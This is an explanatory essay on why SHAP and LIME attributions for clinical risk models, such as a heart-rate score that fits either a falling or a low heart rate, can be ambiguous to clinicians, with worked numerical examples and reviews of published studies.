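# Can clinicians' knowledge resolve ambiguous explanations of medical machine-learning predictions?

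## What do SHAP and LIME show a clinician, and what is the clinician asked to add?

SHAP and LIME explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input a number that represents its share in that prediction. Developers of hospital risk models use them because the models, which may combine hundreds of decision trees, are too complicated to read directly. The clinician sees a ranked list of inputs, for example with "heart rate" at the top and "age" further down. This list is an incomplete explanation, so some researchers propose that clinicians use their medical knowledge to judge whether the model relies on sensible factors.

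### What the model takes in and puts out

A clinical risk model turns a patient's record into a probability. One example is P-WIN, a warning system for the children's intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. It reads 550 values from the electronic record: 335 concern medication, 110 are laboratory results, 103 come from the charts where staff enter vital signs, and two are age and sex. Six groups of decision trees estimate the probability of a critical event (resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned intubation) at horizons from one to twelve hours, and the program averages the six estimates. It issues an alert whenever the probability passes a chosen threshold (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*).

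Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran P-WIN on live data from January to April 2026, with a new estimate every 30 minutes, and hid the alerts from staff. The 1,005 patients had 99 critical events. P-WIN gave an alert 1 to 24 hours before 73% of these events, compared with 39% for the hospital's older rule-based tool and 23% for the staff's twice-daily meetings. But only about 4% of P-WIN's alerts were followed by an event in that window, so a clinician who received one would usually be looking at a child who did not deteriorate in the next day, and would want some reason to take this alert more or less seriously than the last one. Tweedy and colleagues had the software compute SHAP values for each prediction to help clinicians make that judgement.

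Such a model can use one measurement in many inputs. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) describes circEWS, an earlier system that predicts circulatory failure in adults up to eight hours ahead. The system builds 5,278 inputs from 710 recorded variables. The inputs for heart rate are its current value, summaries of its history over several time spans, a record of how often staff measured it, and typical shapes in its curve.

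### SHAP

An attribution is a number saying how much one input contributed to one prediction, according to a stated method. For SHAP the statement comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their attributions add up to the prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for patient x, and φ₁ to φₙ are the attributions of the n inputs. SHAP compares patient x with a baseline, which is either one reference patient or a group of patients. The first term, φ₀, is the model's prediction for that reference patient, or its average prediction for the group.

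The hard part is dividing the difference fairly when inputs work together. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Start from the baseline and switch the inputs to the patient's own values one at a time, noting how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the rule averages over every possible order. In symbols:

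φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others come from the baseline. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added to S.

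Suppose a model has two inputs that stay fixed during a hospital stay: whether the patient is over 70 and whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The baseline is a younger patient without the disease, and the prediction being explained is for a patient who is over 70 and has it.

| Inputs set to the patient's values | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 5% |
| Age only | 15% |
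| Kidney disease only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

The two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. Age adds 10 points if it comes first (from 5 to 15) and 20 if it comes second (from 10 to 30), so its attribution is 15. Kidney disease adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its attribution is 10. Adding both attributions to the starting value of 5 gives the final prediction of 30.

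The two scores in the example also don't show that the inputs interact. Ten of the 30 points appear only when old age and kidney disease occur together, and the Shapley rule gives half of them to each input. A clinician who reads "age: +15" cannot tell that five of those points would be absent for a patient of the same age with healthy kidneys.

For a model that adds up weighted inputs, when those inputs vary independently, the formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), the weight times the patient's distance from the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley rule is the only additive one with three properties: the attributions sum to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never drops when a change in the model makes that input count for at least as much as before. These properties don't determine how to fill in the inputs outside S, and common versions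 of SHAP draw them from other patients as though all inputs were independent. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, warn that an input closely tied to the outcome can then get a low score because a correlated input has already supplied much of the same information. With 550 inputs there are far too many sets to evaluate them all, so software either samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

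### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME, which leaves the complex model unchanged and builds a simple model that imitates it on cases similar to the one being explained.

1. Perturb the case. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, with some inputs removed or changed in each.
2. Query the model. Each copy goes through the complex model, which returns a prediction f(z) for copy z.
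3. Weight by closeness. A copy at distance D from the real patient gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
4. Fit a linear model g, limited to a handful of inputs, by making the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. The weights of g are the explanation.

A LIME weight is therefore a kind of local slope, while a SHAP value is a distance from a baseline. (Lundberg and Lee showed that the LIME procedure returns Shapley values under one particular choice of closeness weights, but LIME uses different weights.) A straight line also fits badly where the model's output curves. Suppose a model assigns high risk to both very low and very high heart rates. If the altered copies cover both extremes, the slopes cancel and heart rate may get a weight near zero, although the model depends on it heavily. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this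 problem and suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user.

Both methods describe a model, so their explanations can change from one model to another. Salih and colleagues trained four models with similar accuracy on data from 1,500 people to recognise those who had had a heart attack. SHAP ranked body mass index third in one model and last in two others. For the same person, LIME counted alcohol consumption towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. All four explanations may be right about their own model, but they cannot all be right about alcohol.

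### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. It is plausible if it agrees with what a clinician believes about the disease or the patient. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two and argued for evaluating them separately.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration make the same demand for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*. Their example of a plausible explanation lists high blood pressure and cholesterol as important for predicting heart disease. A cardiologist would find this plausible whether or not the model had used either factor. They also describe an image classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the picture. An explanation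 that highlights the background looks absurd to a radiologist, even though it accurately describes how the flawed classifier works.

A hospital would surely want to see that second explanation. Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before faithfulness and sending only the methods that pass both on to trials with clinicians. This order is a little awkward because, unless the model used for the check is known to be sound, a method could fail the plausibility check for exposing a fault in the model.

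Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons, and who has no way to tell that the account is false. In their view, people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations therefore measure only plausibility.

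An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing true about how the system reaches its answers. A milder version of this seems to occur with language models that explain their own answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) put closed-source models through four tests of medical reasoning and found that their explanations were often plausible but only weakly faithful.

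Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg would assess whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of cases.

SHAP and LIME explanations can also lose faithfulness when a clinician interprets them. If the display shows "heart rate: +8", a clinician might interpret this as "the model is reacting to the fall in heart rate". But the same +8 could come from a heart rate that is low but has not fallen, so the interpretation may be false even if the software computed the attribution correctly.

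### The proposal and its supporters

The idea that a doctor's knowledge completes the explanation dates back to the paper that introduced LIME. In Ribeiro and colleagues' opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. The example is only an illustration, and the people who chose between classifiers in the paper's experiments were non-experts.

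*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea a step in a safety process. Developers rank the model's inputs by their attributions and show the ranking to clinicians, who judge whether the predictions rest on clinically meaningful factors. If the clinicians judge that they do, the ranking becomes evidence that the model has learned a valid medical association. Jia and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator.

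They considered showing clinicians if-then rules instead, which some explanation methods produce, such as "if heart rate has fallen by more than 40 beats in six hours, predict high risk". They prefer rankings, partly because clinicians say they want to know which inputs drive a prediction so that they can compare the model with their own judgement. They also point out that machine learning is most valuable where medicine has no agreed rules. Clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on a rule, and there is evidence that an individual clinician may distrust even an extracted rule that was right in every test case. Finally, with rankings, regulators could approve a model without waiting for experts to agree on universal rules.

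A ranking is easier to agree on partly because it commits the reader to less. The invented rule above includes a direction, a time span and a size, and a cardiologist could object to any of them. A ranking that lists heart rate as important includes none of these, so two clinicians could both approve it while holding opposite views of what the model does with heart rate.

Jia and colleagues write that attribution methods describe a model's behaviour but do not show whether that behaviour is justified, and that the role of clinical judgement is to "close the loop". They add that explanations are not enough to assure safety. They do not examine whether the clinician is judging the model's behaviour or a plausible interpretation of it.

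In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought was at risk. These clinicians repeatedly said that knowing the inputs behind the prediction was crucial, above all when the model disagreed with them. One senior emergency clinician said of an unexplained conflict between the model and the current protocol, "we are going to be nervous". A junior colleague in intensive care said that a number without an explanation would carry less weight in the decision.

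The interviews used a small convenience sample of people already familiar with machine learning, the alarm was hypothetical, and the interview guide included a direct question about whether the top measurements driving a prediction would be useful. The interviews are decent evidence that clinicians want to make the comparison, but they give no evidence that clinicians can make it correctly. The intensive-care clinicians also wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to the prediction, which a ranking of inputs may not show.

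In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) argue both sides of the question for intensive care. They support explanations on grounds of accountability, since it is unclear how a doctor can answer for a decision that rests on a model nobody understands. They also cite Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Their strongest example is a model that predicted hospital deaths from a large number of variables in the record, none of them selected beforehand. Inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the predictions would go wrong for reasons unrelated to illness.

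On the other hand, they note that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and that clinicians rarely have to explain their own intuitions to the standard people demand of software. A model that reliably outperforms clinicians might deserve to be used without an explanation. They also consider methods such as SHAP and LIME prone to approximation, and report that clinicians seem less able to catch a model's major errors when its predictions come with explanations. They conclude that explainability is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for trust.

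The priest's visit is the proposal's strongest example, but it is a special case. The input's name was enough to cause concern, so nobody had to work out which aspect of the visit the model used. Heart rate would not cause the same concern, because every clinician expects to find it on the list.

### Reviewing a model and reading one patient's explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a model enough to deploy it and trusting a prediction enough to act on it. In a hospital, these judgments are separate tasks, but the proposal to resolve ambiguous explanations with clinicians' knowledge often treats them as one.

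A clinician who reviews a model before use judges whether it is fit for their hospital, and has time to ask the developers to remove an input or run another check. The reviewer sees results from many patients, but usually as an average, which loses information. Hyland and colleagues, for example, ranked the inputs of circEWS by the mean size of their SHAP values, ignoring plus and minus signs. An input that adds 10 points for half the patients and subtracts 10 for the rest therefore ranks the same as one that adds 10 for everyone.

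The clinician at the bedside sees positive and negative scores for one patient and has minutes to decide whether to act on the alert. They may know things that the record lacks or the model doesn't use, for example that a drug given an hour ago was meant to slow the heart. But they normally can't question the model further, and they can learn little about the next patient from one sensible-looking explanation. If a reviewer misreads an explanation, though, the mistake remains when the model goes into use and affects every patient it monitors.

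Jia and colleagues separate the two stages in a summary of who needs which explanation. They assign averaged rankings to developers, regulators, hospital managers and insurers, and single-patient rankings to clinicians and patients. But their argument for the averaged rankings depends on clinicians judging them. It also appeals to clinicians' wish to compare the reasons for a model's prediction with their own, which the clinicians in Toronto expressed while imagining an alarm for a single patient.

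## Why can the same attribution fit both a falling and a low heart rate?

A positive SHAP score for heart rate often doesn't show whether the model is responding to a fall in heart rate or to a low current value. Sometimes the same formula can be written equally well as a response to the fall or as a response to two levels, the earlier and current heart rates. In other cases, a model that responds to the fall differs from one that responds to the low value, but both produce identical attributions for the patient being viewed.

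Two invented examples show how this happens. The models take as input a patient's heart rate six hours ago ("earlier") and at present ("now"). The patient's heart rate was 110 earlier and is 70 now. The baseline is a single reference patient with a heart rate of 85 at both times, so "low" here only means lower than 85.

### One model, described in two ways

The first model computes a risk score:

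risk score = −0.01 × now − 0.02 × (now − earlier)

A higher score means a higher risk. The score is not a probability, so it can be negative. The first term raises the score when the current heart rate is low, and the second raises it when the heart rate has fallen. The baseline patient scores −0.85 and the patient scores −0.70 + 0.80 = 0.10, so SHAP divides a difference of 0.95 among the features.

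Suppose the software treats the two readings as the inputs. Collecting terms gives:

risk score = −0.03 × now + 0.02 × earlier

For a weighted sum like this, each input's attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline. "Now" gets −0.03 × (70 − 85) = +0.45, and "earlier" gets 0.02 × (110 − 85) = +0.50.

Now suppose the software treats the level (the current heart rate) and the trend (the current heart rate minus the earlier one) as the inputs. The level's attribution is −0.01 × (70 − 85) = +0.15, and the trend's is −0.02 × (−40 − 0) = +0.80.

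Both explanations add up to 0.95 and are faithful to the same model. But in the first, the two readings count about equally, while in the second, the trend counts more than five times as much as the level.

The scores differ because each choice of inputs leads SHAP through different hypothetical patients:

| Inputs | Switched to the patient's value | Earlier | Now | Score | Change from baseline |
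| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two readings | Earlier | 110 | 85 | −0.35 | +0.50 |
| Two readings | Now | 85 | 70 | −0.40 | +0.45 |
| Level and trend | Level | 70 | 70 | −0.70 | +0.15 |
| Level and trend | Trend | 125 | 85 | −0.05 | +0.80 |

Switching only the level produces a patient whose heart rate has been 70 all along. Switching only the trend produces a patient whose heart rate fell by 40 beats per minute to 85, so it must have started at 125.

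Even the score for "trend" depends on which heart rate the developer pairs it with. Using the earlier heart rate instead of the current one turns the formula into −0.01 × earlier − 0.03 × trend. The trend then gets +1.20 and the earlier heart rate gets −0.25, which again add up to 0.95. The two trend scores correspond to different ways of removing the fall. The model's output would be 0.80 lower if the patient's heart rate had been 70 throughout, and 1.20 lower if it had stayed at 110.

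For this model, we can tell whether the score reflects the trend or the level only after specifying which readings to change. Raising both readings by 10 keeps the fall at 40 beats and lowers the score by 0.10, which is the effect of the level for a given trend. Raising only the earlier reading by 10 makes the fall steeper, keeps the current level at 70 and raises the score by 0.20. Raising only the current reading by 10 lowers the score by 0.30, but this combines both effects because it raises the level and reduces the fall.

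A clinician could also describe the model without mentioning a fall, by saying that a fast heart rate six hours ago adds risk and so does a slow one now. This is arguably a different claim about disease from "a falling heart rate is dangerous", but both describe the same arithmetic in the model, so no experiment on the model could show that one is right and the other wrong.

### Which descriptions change the scores

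Many ways of re-expressing a model's inputs leave the attributions unchanged. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists as a desirable property of an attribution method that it gives a temperature the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) shows that Shapley values stay the same under any smooth, reversible recoding of each variable on its own. A developer could therefore replace each heart rate with the average time between beats without changing any attribution. This result does not cover replacing two heart rate readings with a level and a trend, because the trend combines both readings into one input.

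An attribution can also depend on which variables count as separate inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which the relative importance of two variables depends on whether a third is treated as its own input, even though the functions in the two cases are effectively the same.

Experiments with real data have mostly studied a different change, grouping a number into ranges. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, they replaced the exact age with the middle value of one of 12 age bands, without changing the model. Age dropped from first to fifth place in the SHAP ranking. They warn that a lender could use this to hide how much its model relies on age.

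Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that grouping ages in such a test changes the numbers the model receives as well as their description. SHAP then explains the model's output for a slightly different person, against a slightly different baseline. Patel grouped ages in six ways, again with a fixed income model, and the SHAP score for age changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did when the software was rerun with new random samples. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, though, and the top three typically stayed the same. Grouping may therefore do little harm to someone who looks only at the top of the ranking.

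Both heart rate readings can be recovered from their level and trend, so using level and trend instead loses no information, unlike grouping ages into bands. The model's predictions stay exactly the same, but the attributions and the feature names listed in the explanation change.

### Two rules with the same attributions

In the second example the models really are different. Each one outputs 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert.

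- Rule A gives an alert if the heart rate has fallen by at least 30.
- Rule B gives an alert if the heart rate was at least 100 and is now at most 75.

With the two readings as inputs, SHAP needs each rule's output for four combinations:

| Earlier | Now | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 85 | 0 (no fall) | 0 (85 is under 100) |
| 110 | 85 | 0 (fall of 25) | 0 (85 is over 75) |
| 85 | 70 | 0 (fall of 15) | 0 (85 is under 100) |
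| 110 | 70 | 1 (fall of 40) | 1 (both conditions hold) |

Under both rules, the reading SHAP switches first adds 0 and the reading it switches second adds 1. Each reading comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. The display therefore shows "earlier +0.5, now +0.5" for both rules.

A clinician might interpret these scores as "the model is reacting to the fall in heart rate". This is true of Rule A but only partly true of Rule B. Every patient who sets off Rule B has had a fall of at least 25, but a fall that starts below 100 never sets it off, however steep. Unlike in the first example, the question of which rule the model follows has an answer, because the rules give different results for some other patients. SHAP didn't evaluate any of those patients when it computed this explanation.

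A baseline group would add more combinations, and the two rules might give different outputs for one of them. If the group included someone with a current heart rate of 80, SHAP would evaluate the combination of 110 earlier and 80 now, which triggers Rule A but not Rule B. The two rules could then get different scores. This would help a researcher who had both sets of scores, but a clinician sees only one model's scores and has nothing to compare them with.

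The ambiguity grows with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has about a million combinations of patient and baseline values, and SHAP condenses the outputs for all of them into 20 attributions. Any given set of attributions therefore fits a great many different models.

### What LIME would show

The first model is a weighted sum, so LIME recovers it exactly. Its weights are −0.03 for "now" and +0.02 for "earlier", or −0.01 for the level and −0.02 for the trend if those are the inputs. The weights, like the SHAP scores, therefore depend on how the inputs are described. They are also easy to misread in a new way. The negative weight for "now" means that a higher reading would lower the score, but a reader could take it to mean that this patient's low current heart rate lowers the score, when in fact it raises it.

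For the two rules, the result depends on how widely LIME spreads its altered copies of the patient. Suppose that after the weighting for closeness they form a bell curve around the patient's values, with a standard deviation of 10 beats for each reading. The best-fitting straight line then has these slopes per beat:

| Model | Earlier | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | +0.022 | −0.022 |
| Rule B | +0.017 | −0.030 |
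| Rule B with 105 in place of 100 | +0.024 | −0.024 |

The signs are the same in every row: a higher earlier reading or a lower current one makes an alert more likely. The sizes of the slopes differ between Rules A and B, but slopes of equal size don't show that a rule measures a trend. A trend rule has them because raising both readings equally leaves the trend unchanged, but the rule in the third row also has them and never subtracts one reading from the other. The original Rule B has unequal slopes only because the patient is 5 beats from one cut-off and 10 from the other.

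A clinician may not see slopes, because by default, as Patel notes, the standard LIME software sorts each numerical input into quarters and gives a weight to the quarter the patient falls into. If 70 is in the lowest quarter of current heart rates and 110 is in the highest quarter of earlier ones, both would get positive weights under either rule. The line may also describe the model poorly. In Patel's experiment with the slope version, the line accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's output near a typical case.

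### Adding up the scores for one measurement

Many displays add up all the scores that belong to one measurement, so clinicians don't see separate scores for "earlier" and "now". In the first example, both explanations then become "heart rate +0.95". This total is correct, and it is the same whether the explanation uses readings or level and trend, but only because it leaves out everything on which the two explanations differed.

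Adding the scores together can also create an ambiguity. A third rule might give an alert whenever the current heart rate is at most 75, whatever it was earlier. SHAP gives this rule +1 for "now" and 0 for "earlier", which distinguishes it from Rules A and B, where both scores are 0.5. Once the software adds the scores together, all three rules show "heart rate +1".

Developers have good reason to shorten the list of attribution values. Methods such as SHAP and LIME produce one number for every variable at every time step (*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, 2026). In *Prediction of Acid-Base and Potassium Imbalances in Intensive Care Patients*, Phetrittikun, Suvirat and colleagues (2023) used 87 variables over 12 hours in 15-minute steps, which makes more than 4,000 values for one prediction. For their patient display, they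 summed the SHAP values over the time steps and then over the nine conditions their models predict, which include both abnormally low and abnormally high potassium. A low potassium reading presumably raises the predicted risk of low potassium and lowers that of high potassium, so part of its influence would cancel out.

The same team found that both recent and older readings were important to their models, and concluded that the models take the temporal dynamics of the data into account. That conclusion doesn't follow if "dynamics" means change over time. A model that averaged a patient's readings would also use many time points, but it would give the same prediction if the readings came in reverse order.

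The loss is clearest when the model has an explicit input for the trend. In *Use of Machine Learning to Develop and Evaluate Models*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2021) predicted complications after surgery from the records of 111,888 operations. They summarized each signal recorded during the operation with nine statistics, including the minimum, maximum, mean and trend. SHAP gave each statistic its own score, but they added the nine scores together because they did not consider such statistics clinically meaningful. Few clinicians would disagree about some of the nine, such as kurtosis (how heavy a distribution's tails are). But the sum also hid the trend's score, and a clinician would have understood the trend immediately.

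One of their examples is a 65-year-old patient who had a lung removed and whom the model flagged as at risk of pneumonia. Breath volume and breathing rate were among the signals that contributed most to the prediction, and Xue and colleagues suggest this may reflect the switch to ventilating a single lung. A change during the operation is a plausible explanation, but a low average breath volume throughout could have produced the same summed score. Their display has a second panel that shows how far each statistic of an important signal lies from the average of past patients. A clinician can see from this that a trend was unusual, but not how much it contributed to the prediction.

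Researchers explain more recent models in similar ways. Wang, Bai and Jin (2026), in *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, predicted diaphragm weakness and delirium in ventilated patients. They combined the SHAP values of each changing measurement within sliding time windows and plotted the results as a heat map, which they present as showing how evolving vital signs contributed to the risk. The map shows in which period a measurement contributed, but the combined score does not show whether the model used the change within that period or only the values.

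Another way to shorten the list is to drop the plus and minus signs. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* ranks inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over the times when staff took a measurement. This can hide whether a heart rate rose or fell. If the heart rate in the first example had risen from 60 to 70, the model would give −0.50 for "earlier" and +0.45 for "now". The average size is 0.475, the same as for the patient whose heart rate fell from 110 to 70. Adding the signed scores for the rising heart rate would give −0.05, as if heart rate had hardly mattered.

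### Keeping the scores for each time step

A display that keeps every time step avoids the problems of adding attributions up over time, but Rules A and B show that it can still be ambiguous. In *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021) coloured each measurement red at time steps where it raised the predicted risk of death and blue where it lowered it. For one patient, they describe a rising heart rate and falling blood pressure and oxygen four hours before death, and say that the model based its estimate of 86% on these and other observations. The rise is in the patient's data, but a red square at a given hour could mean that the model responded to the rise or only to the high value at that hour.

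*DynSurvX* (2026) explains models that predict how long a patient will survive. It first treats the whole course of a measurement as one input with one Shapley value, then divides the course into time intervals and gives each its own value. If each reading had its own interval, these values would be the +0.45 and +0.50 from the first example. Unlike a single total, they can show when a measurement mattered, but they don't show whether the model responded to the trend.

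In one case, scores for separate times do give evidence about trends. A model that uses the change since yesterday has to use yesterday's value, so if the older values get scores close to zero for all patients, the model probably isn't relying on such changes. *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026) makes this argument about a model designed to find patterns over several days. Nearly all of the SHAP values fell on the most recent day, and the paper concludes that the model relied on the latest "snapshot rather than the trajectory".

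The conclusion is reasonable, but there is some doubt about the method. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found that SHAP and related methods tended to give the current time step the highest scores and to neglect earlier ones, so the concentration on the last day could come partly from the explanation method. The reverse argument also doesn't hold, because large scores for older values show that the model uses the past but not whether it uses an old level, an average or a change.

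### Why the difference matters to clinicians

An ambiguous score for heart rate matters if clinicians care about trends, and those interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* cared a good deal about them. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) spoke to seven doctors and nurses from the intensive care unit of a large teaching hospital in Bristol, in two online groups, about how they make decisions and what they would want from an AI system. Much of the discussion was about when a patient is ready to leave intensive care. One doctor, who wanted to know whether the patient had improved, said "It's all about the trend". Another said that the large amount of data is sometimes easier to see as a trend, and considered trends especially important as a patient approaches discharge.

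The participants also considered levels. One nurse said that a patient's numbers have to be right first, because otherwise the patient would leave the unit and immediately trigger a readmission alert. Another said that a blood pressure of 120/80 is generally normal but quite abnormal for some groups of patients. These clinicians can therefore learn little from a level until they know what is usual for the patient. A trend partly shows this because it compares the patient's values over time. SHAP instead compares the patient with a baseline that the developers chose.

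The study was small. The researchers recruited by word of mouth, each group talked for about 35 minutes, and no senior consultants took part. The interviews covered preferences and working habits, and did not measure how anyone interprets an attribution. Still, people who judge patients by their trends probably also think of trends when they see a score labelled "heart rate".

The participants' other requests could make the ambiguity harder to notice. They wanted a very basic summary first, with the option to click through to more detail. Clark and colleagues suggest that a simplified list of important inputs and a view of the underlying data might meet this need. For the patient in the examples, such a display would put "heart rate +0.95" or "heart rate +1" next to a chart that drops from 110 to 70. Both the score and the chart would be accurate, but a clinician would very likely conclude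 that the model had reacted to the drop. The screen would look the same if the model had only checked whether the current heart rate was at most 75.

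## What else can make a medical attribution ambiguous?

An attribution can be ambiguous even when the input is a single reading rather than a trend. The score for a patient's current blood pressure depends on which other patients SHAP compares the patient with, and on how it handles inputs correlated with blood pressure. The model may also be responding to the fact that someone took a measurement, whatever the result. A different attribution method may rank the inputs differently for the same prediction.

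### The baseline

Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.2 percentage points for each 1 mmHg drop in systolic blood pressure, and a patient in intensive care has a pressure of 100. If the baseline is healthy people with an average of 120, blood pressure gets a score of −0.2 × (100 − 120) = +4 points. If the baseline is other intensive-care patients with an average of 90, it gets −0.2 × (100 − 90) = −2 points. Both scores are faithful to the model, because the patient's pressure is worse than the healthy average but better than the intensive-care average. But a clinician who sees "blood pressure −2" without knowing the baseline could easily conclude that the model treats a pressure of 100 as normal.

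*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* gives a real example of a model that predicts whether a 74-year-old man will die within 15 years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex got large scores. When he was compared only with older men, his sex no longer counted, his age counted for less, and his physical activity counted for much more.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions should change with the baseline, since changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They object only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one correct attribution. By this standard, a bedside display that lists only input names and scores would be at fault because it doesn't state the baseline.

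Developers also have to decide how many sick patients to include in the baseline group. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues explained a model of hospital death built on intensive-care records. They computed SHAP values first with a baseline group that had the same death rate as the records, 8.8%, and then with one in which half the patients had died. The ranking of the inputs changed, although those at the very top and bottom stayed roughly where they were.

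Liu and colleagues recommend the half-and-half group, partly because it removed most of the "abnormal" scores, such as an age score that went against the general pattern of risk rising with age. That is mainly an argument about plausibility, because an odd score may correctly describe what the model does with an unusual patient. They also found that new models built from only the top-ranked inputs generally predicted better when both the baseline group and the patients being explained were balanced in this way. This is a good reason to use balanced groups for choosing inputs, but it doesn't show which comparison a clinician needs for one patient.

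Even with a fixed policy, chance has some influence on the attribution. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system whose baseline is 100 randomly drawn stretches of patient data, of which only four or five precede an event. Its developers redrew the baseline ten times at each of several sizes and compared the lists of the top five inputs. The average overlap between lists was 0.776 with 25 stretches and 0.869 with 100, and larger samples barely increased it. So the inputs listed at the bedside can change even when the patient and the model stay the same.

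### Correlated inputs

Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys remove from the blood, so both usually rise when the kidneys fail. A model given both can use either one, or a mixture, and make nearly the same predictions. SHAP can divide the credit for a prediction between them in two established ways.

Interventional and conditional (also called observational) Shapley values differ in how the software fills in an input that it has not yet switched to the patient's value. If that input is creatinine, the interventional method draws it from the baseline group regardless of the patient's urea, which breaks the correlation between the two. The conditional method draws it from patients with similar urea, which keeps the correlation.

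Suppose a patient's creatinine and urea are both two standard deviations above average, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Among patients with this urea, the average creatinine is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean (assuming bell-shaped distributions). Three models all add 6 points to this patient's risk score:

| Model's formula | Interventional: creatinine / urea | Conditional: creatinine / urea |
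| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × creatinine | 6 / 0 | 3.6 / 2.4 |
| 1.5 × creatinine + 1.5 × urea | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 × urea | 0 / 6 | 2.4 / 3.6 |

In the first row, the model never uses urea. The conditional method still gives urea 2.4 points, because knowing the urea alone would lead us to expect a score of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. The interventional scores show which inputs the model's output depends on, while the conditional scores show roughly which of this patient's results help us predict that output.

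*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice of method a catch-22. The interventional method runs the model on patients who could not exist. For example, if the inputs include the earlier heart rate, the current one and the change between them, the software will run the model on a patient whose heart rate went from 110 to 70 with a change of zero. No such case appeared in the training data, so the model's output may be close to arbitrary, but it is still used to calculate the attribution. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but did not discriminate on these artificial ones, so that SHAP made them look fair.

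The conditional method avoids most impossible patients, but someone has to estimate how every set of inputs relates to the rest, and the scores depend on which inputs the developer lists. In an earlier example, old age got 15 points and kidney disease got 10. Suppose the hospital records kidney disease in two places that always agree, and the software treats them as two inputs. With the same four predictions as before, the conditional method gives age 16.7 points and each kidney record about 4.2. The total for kidney disease falls from 10 points to 8.3, even though the model's predictions are the same for every real patient.

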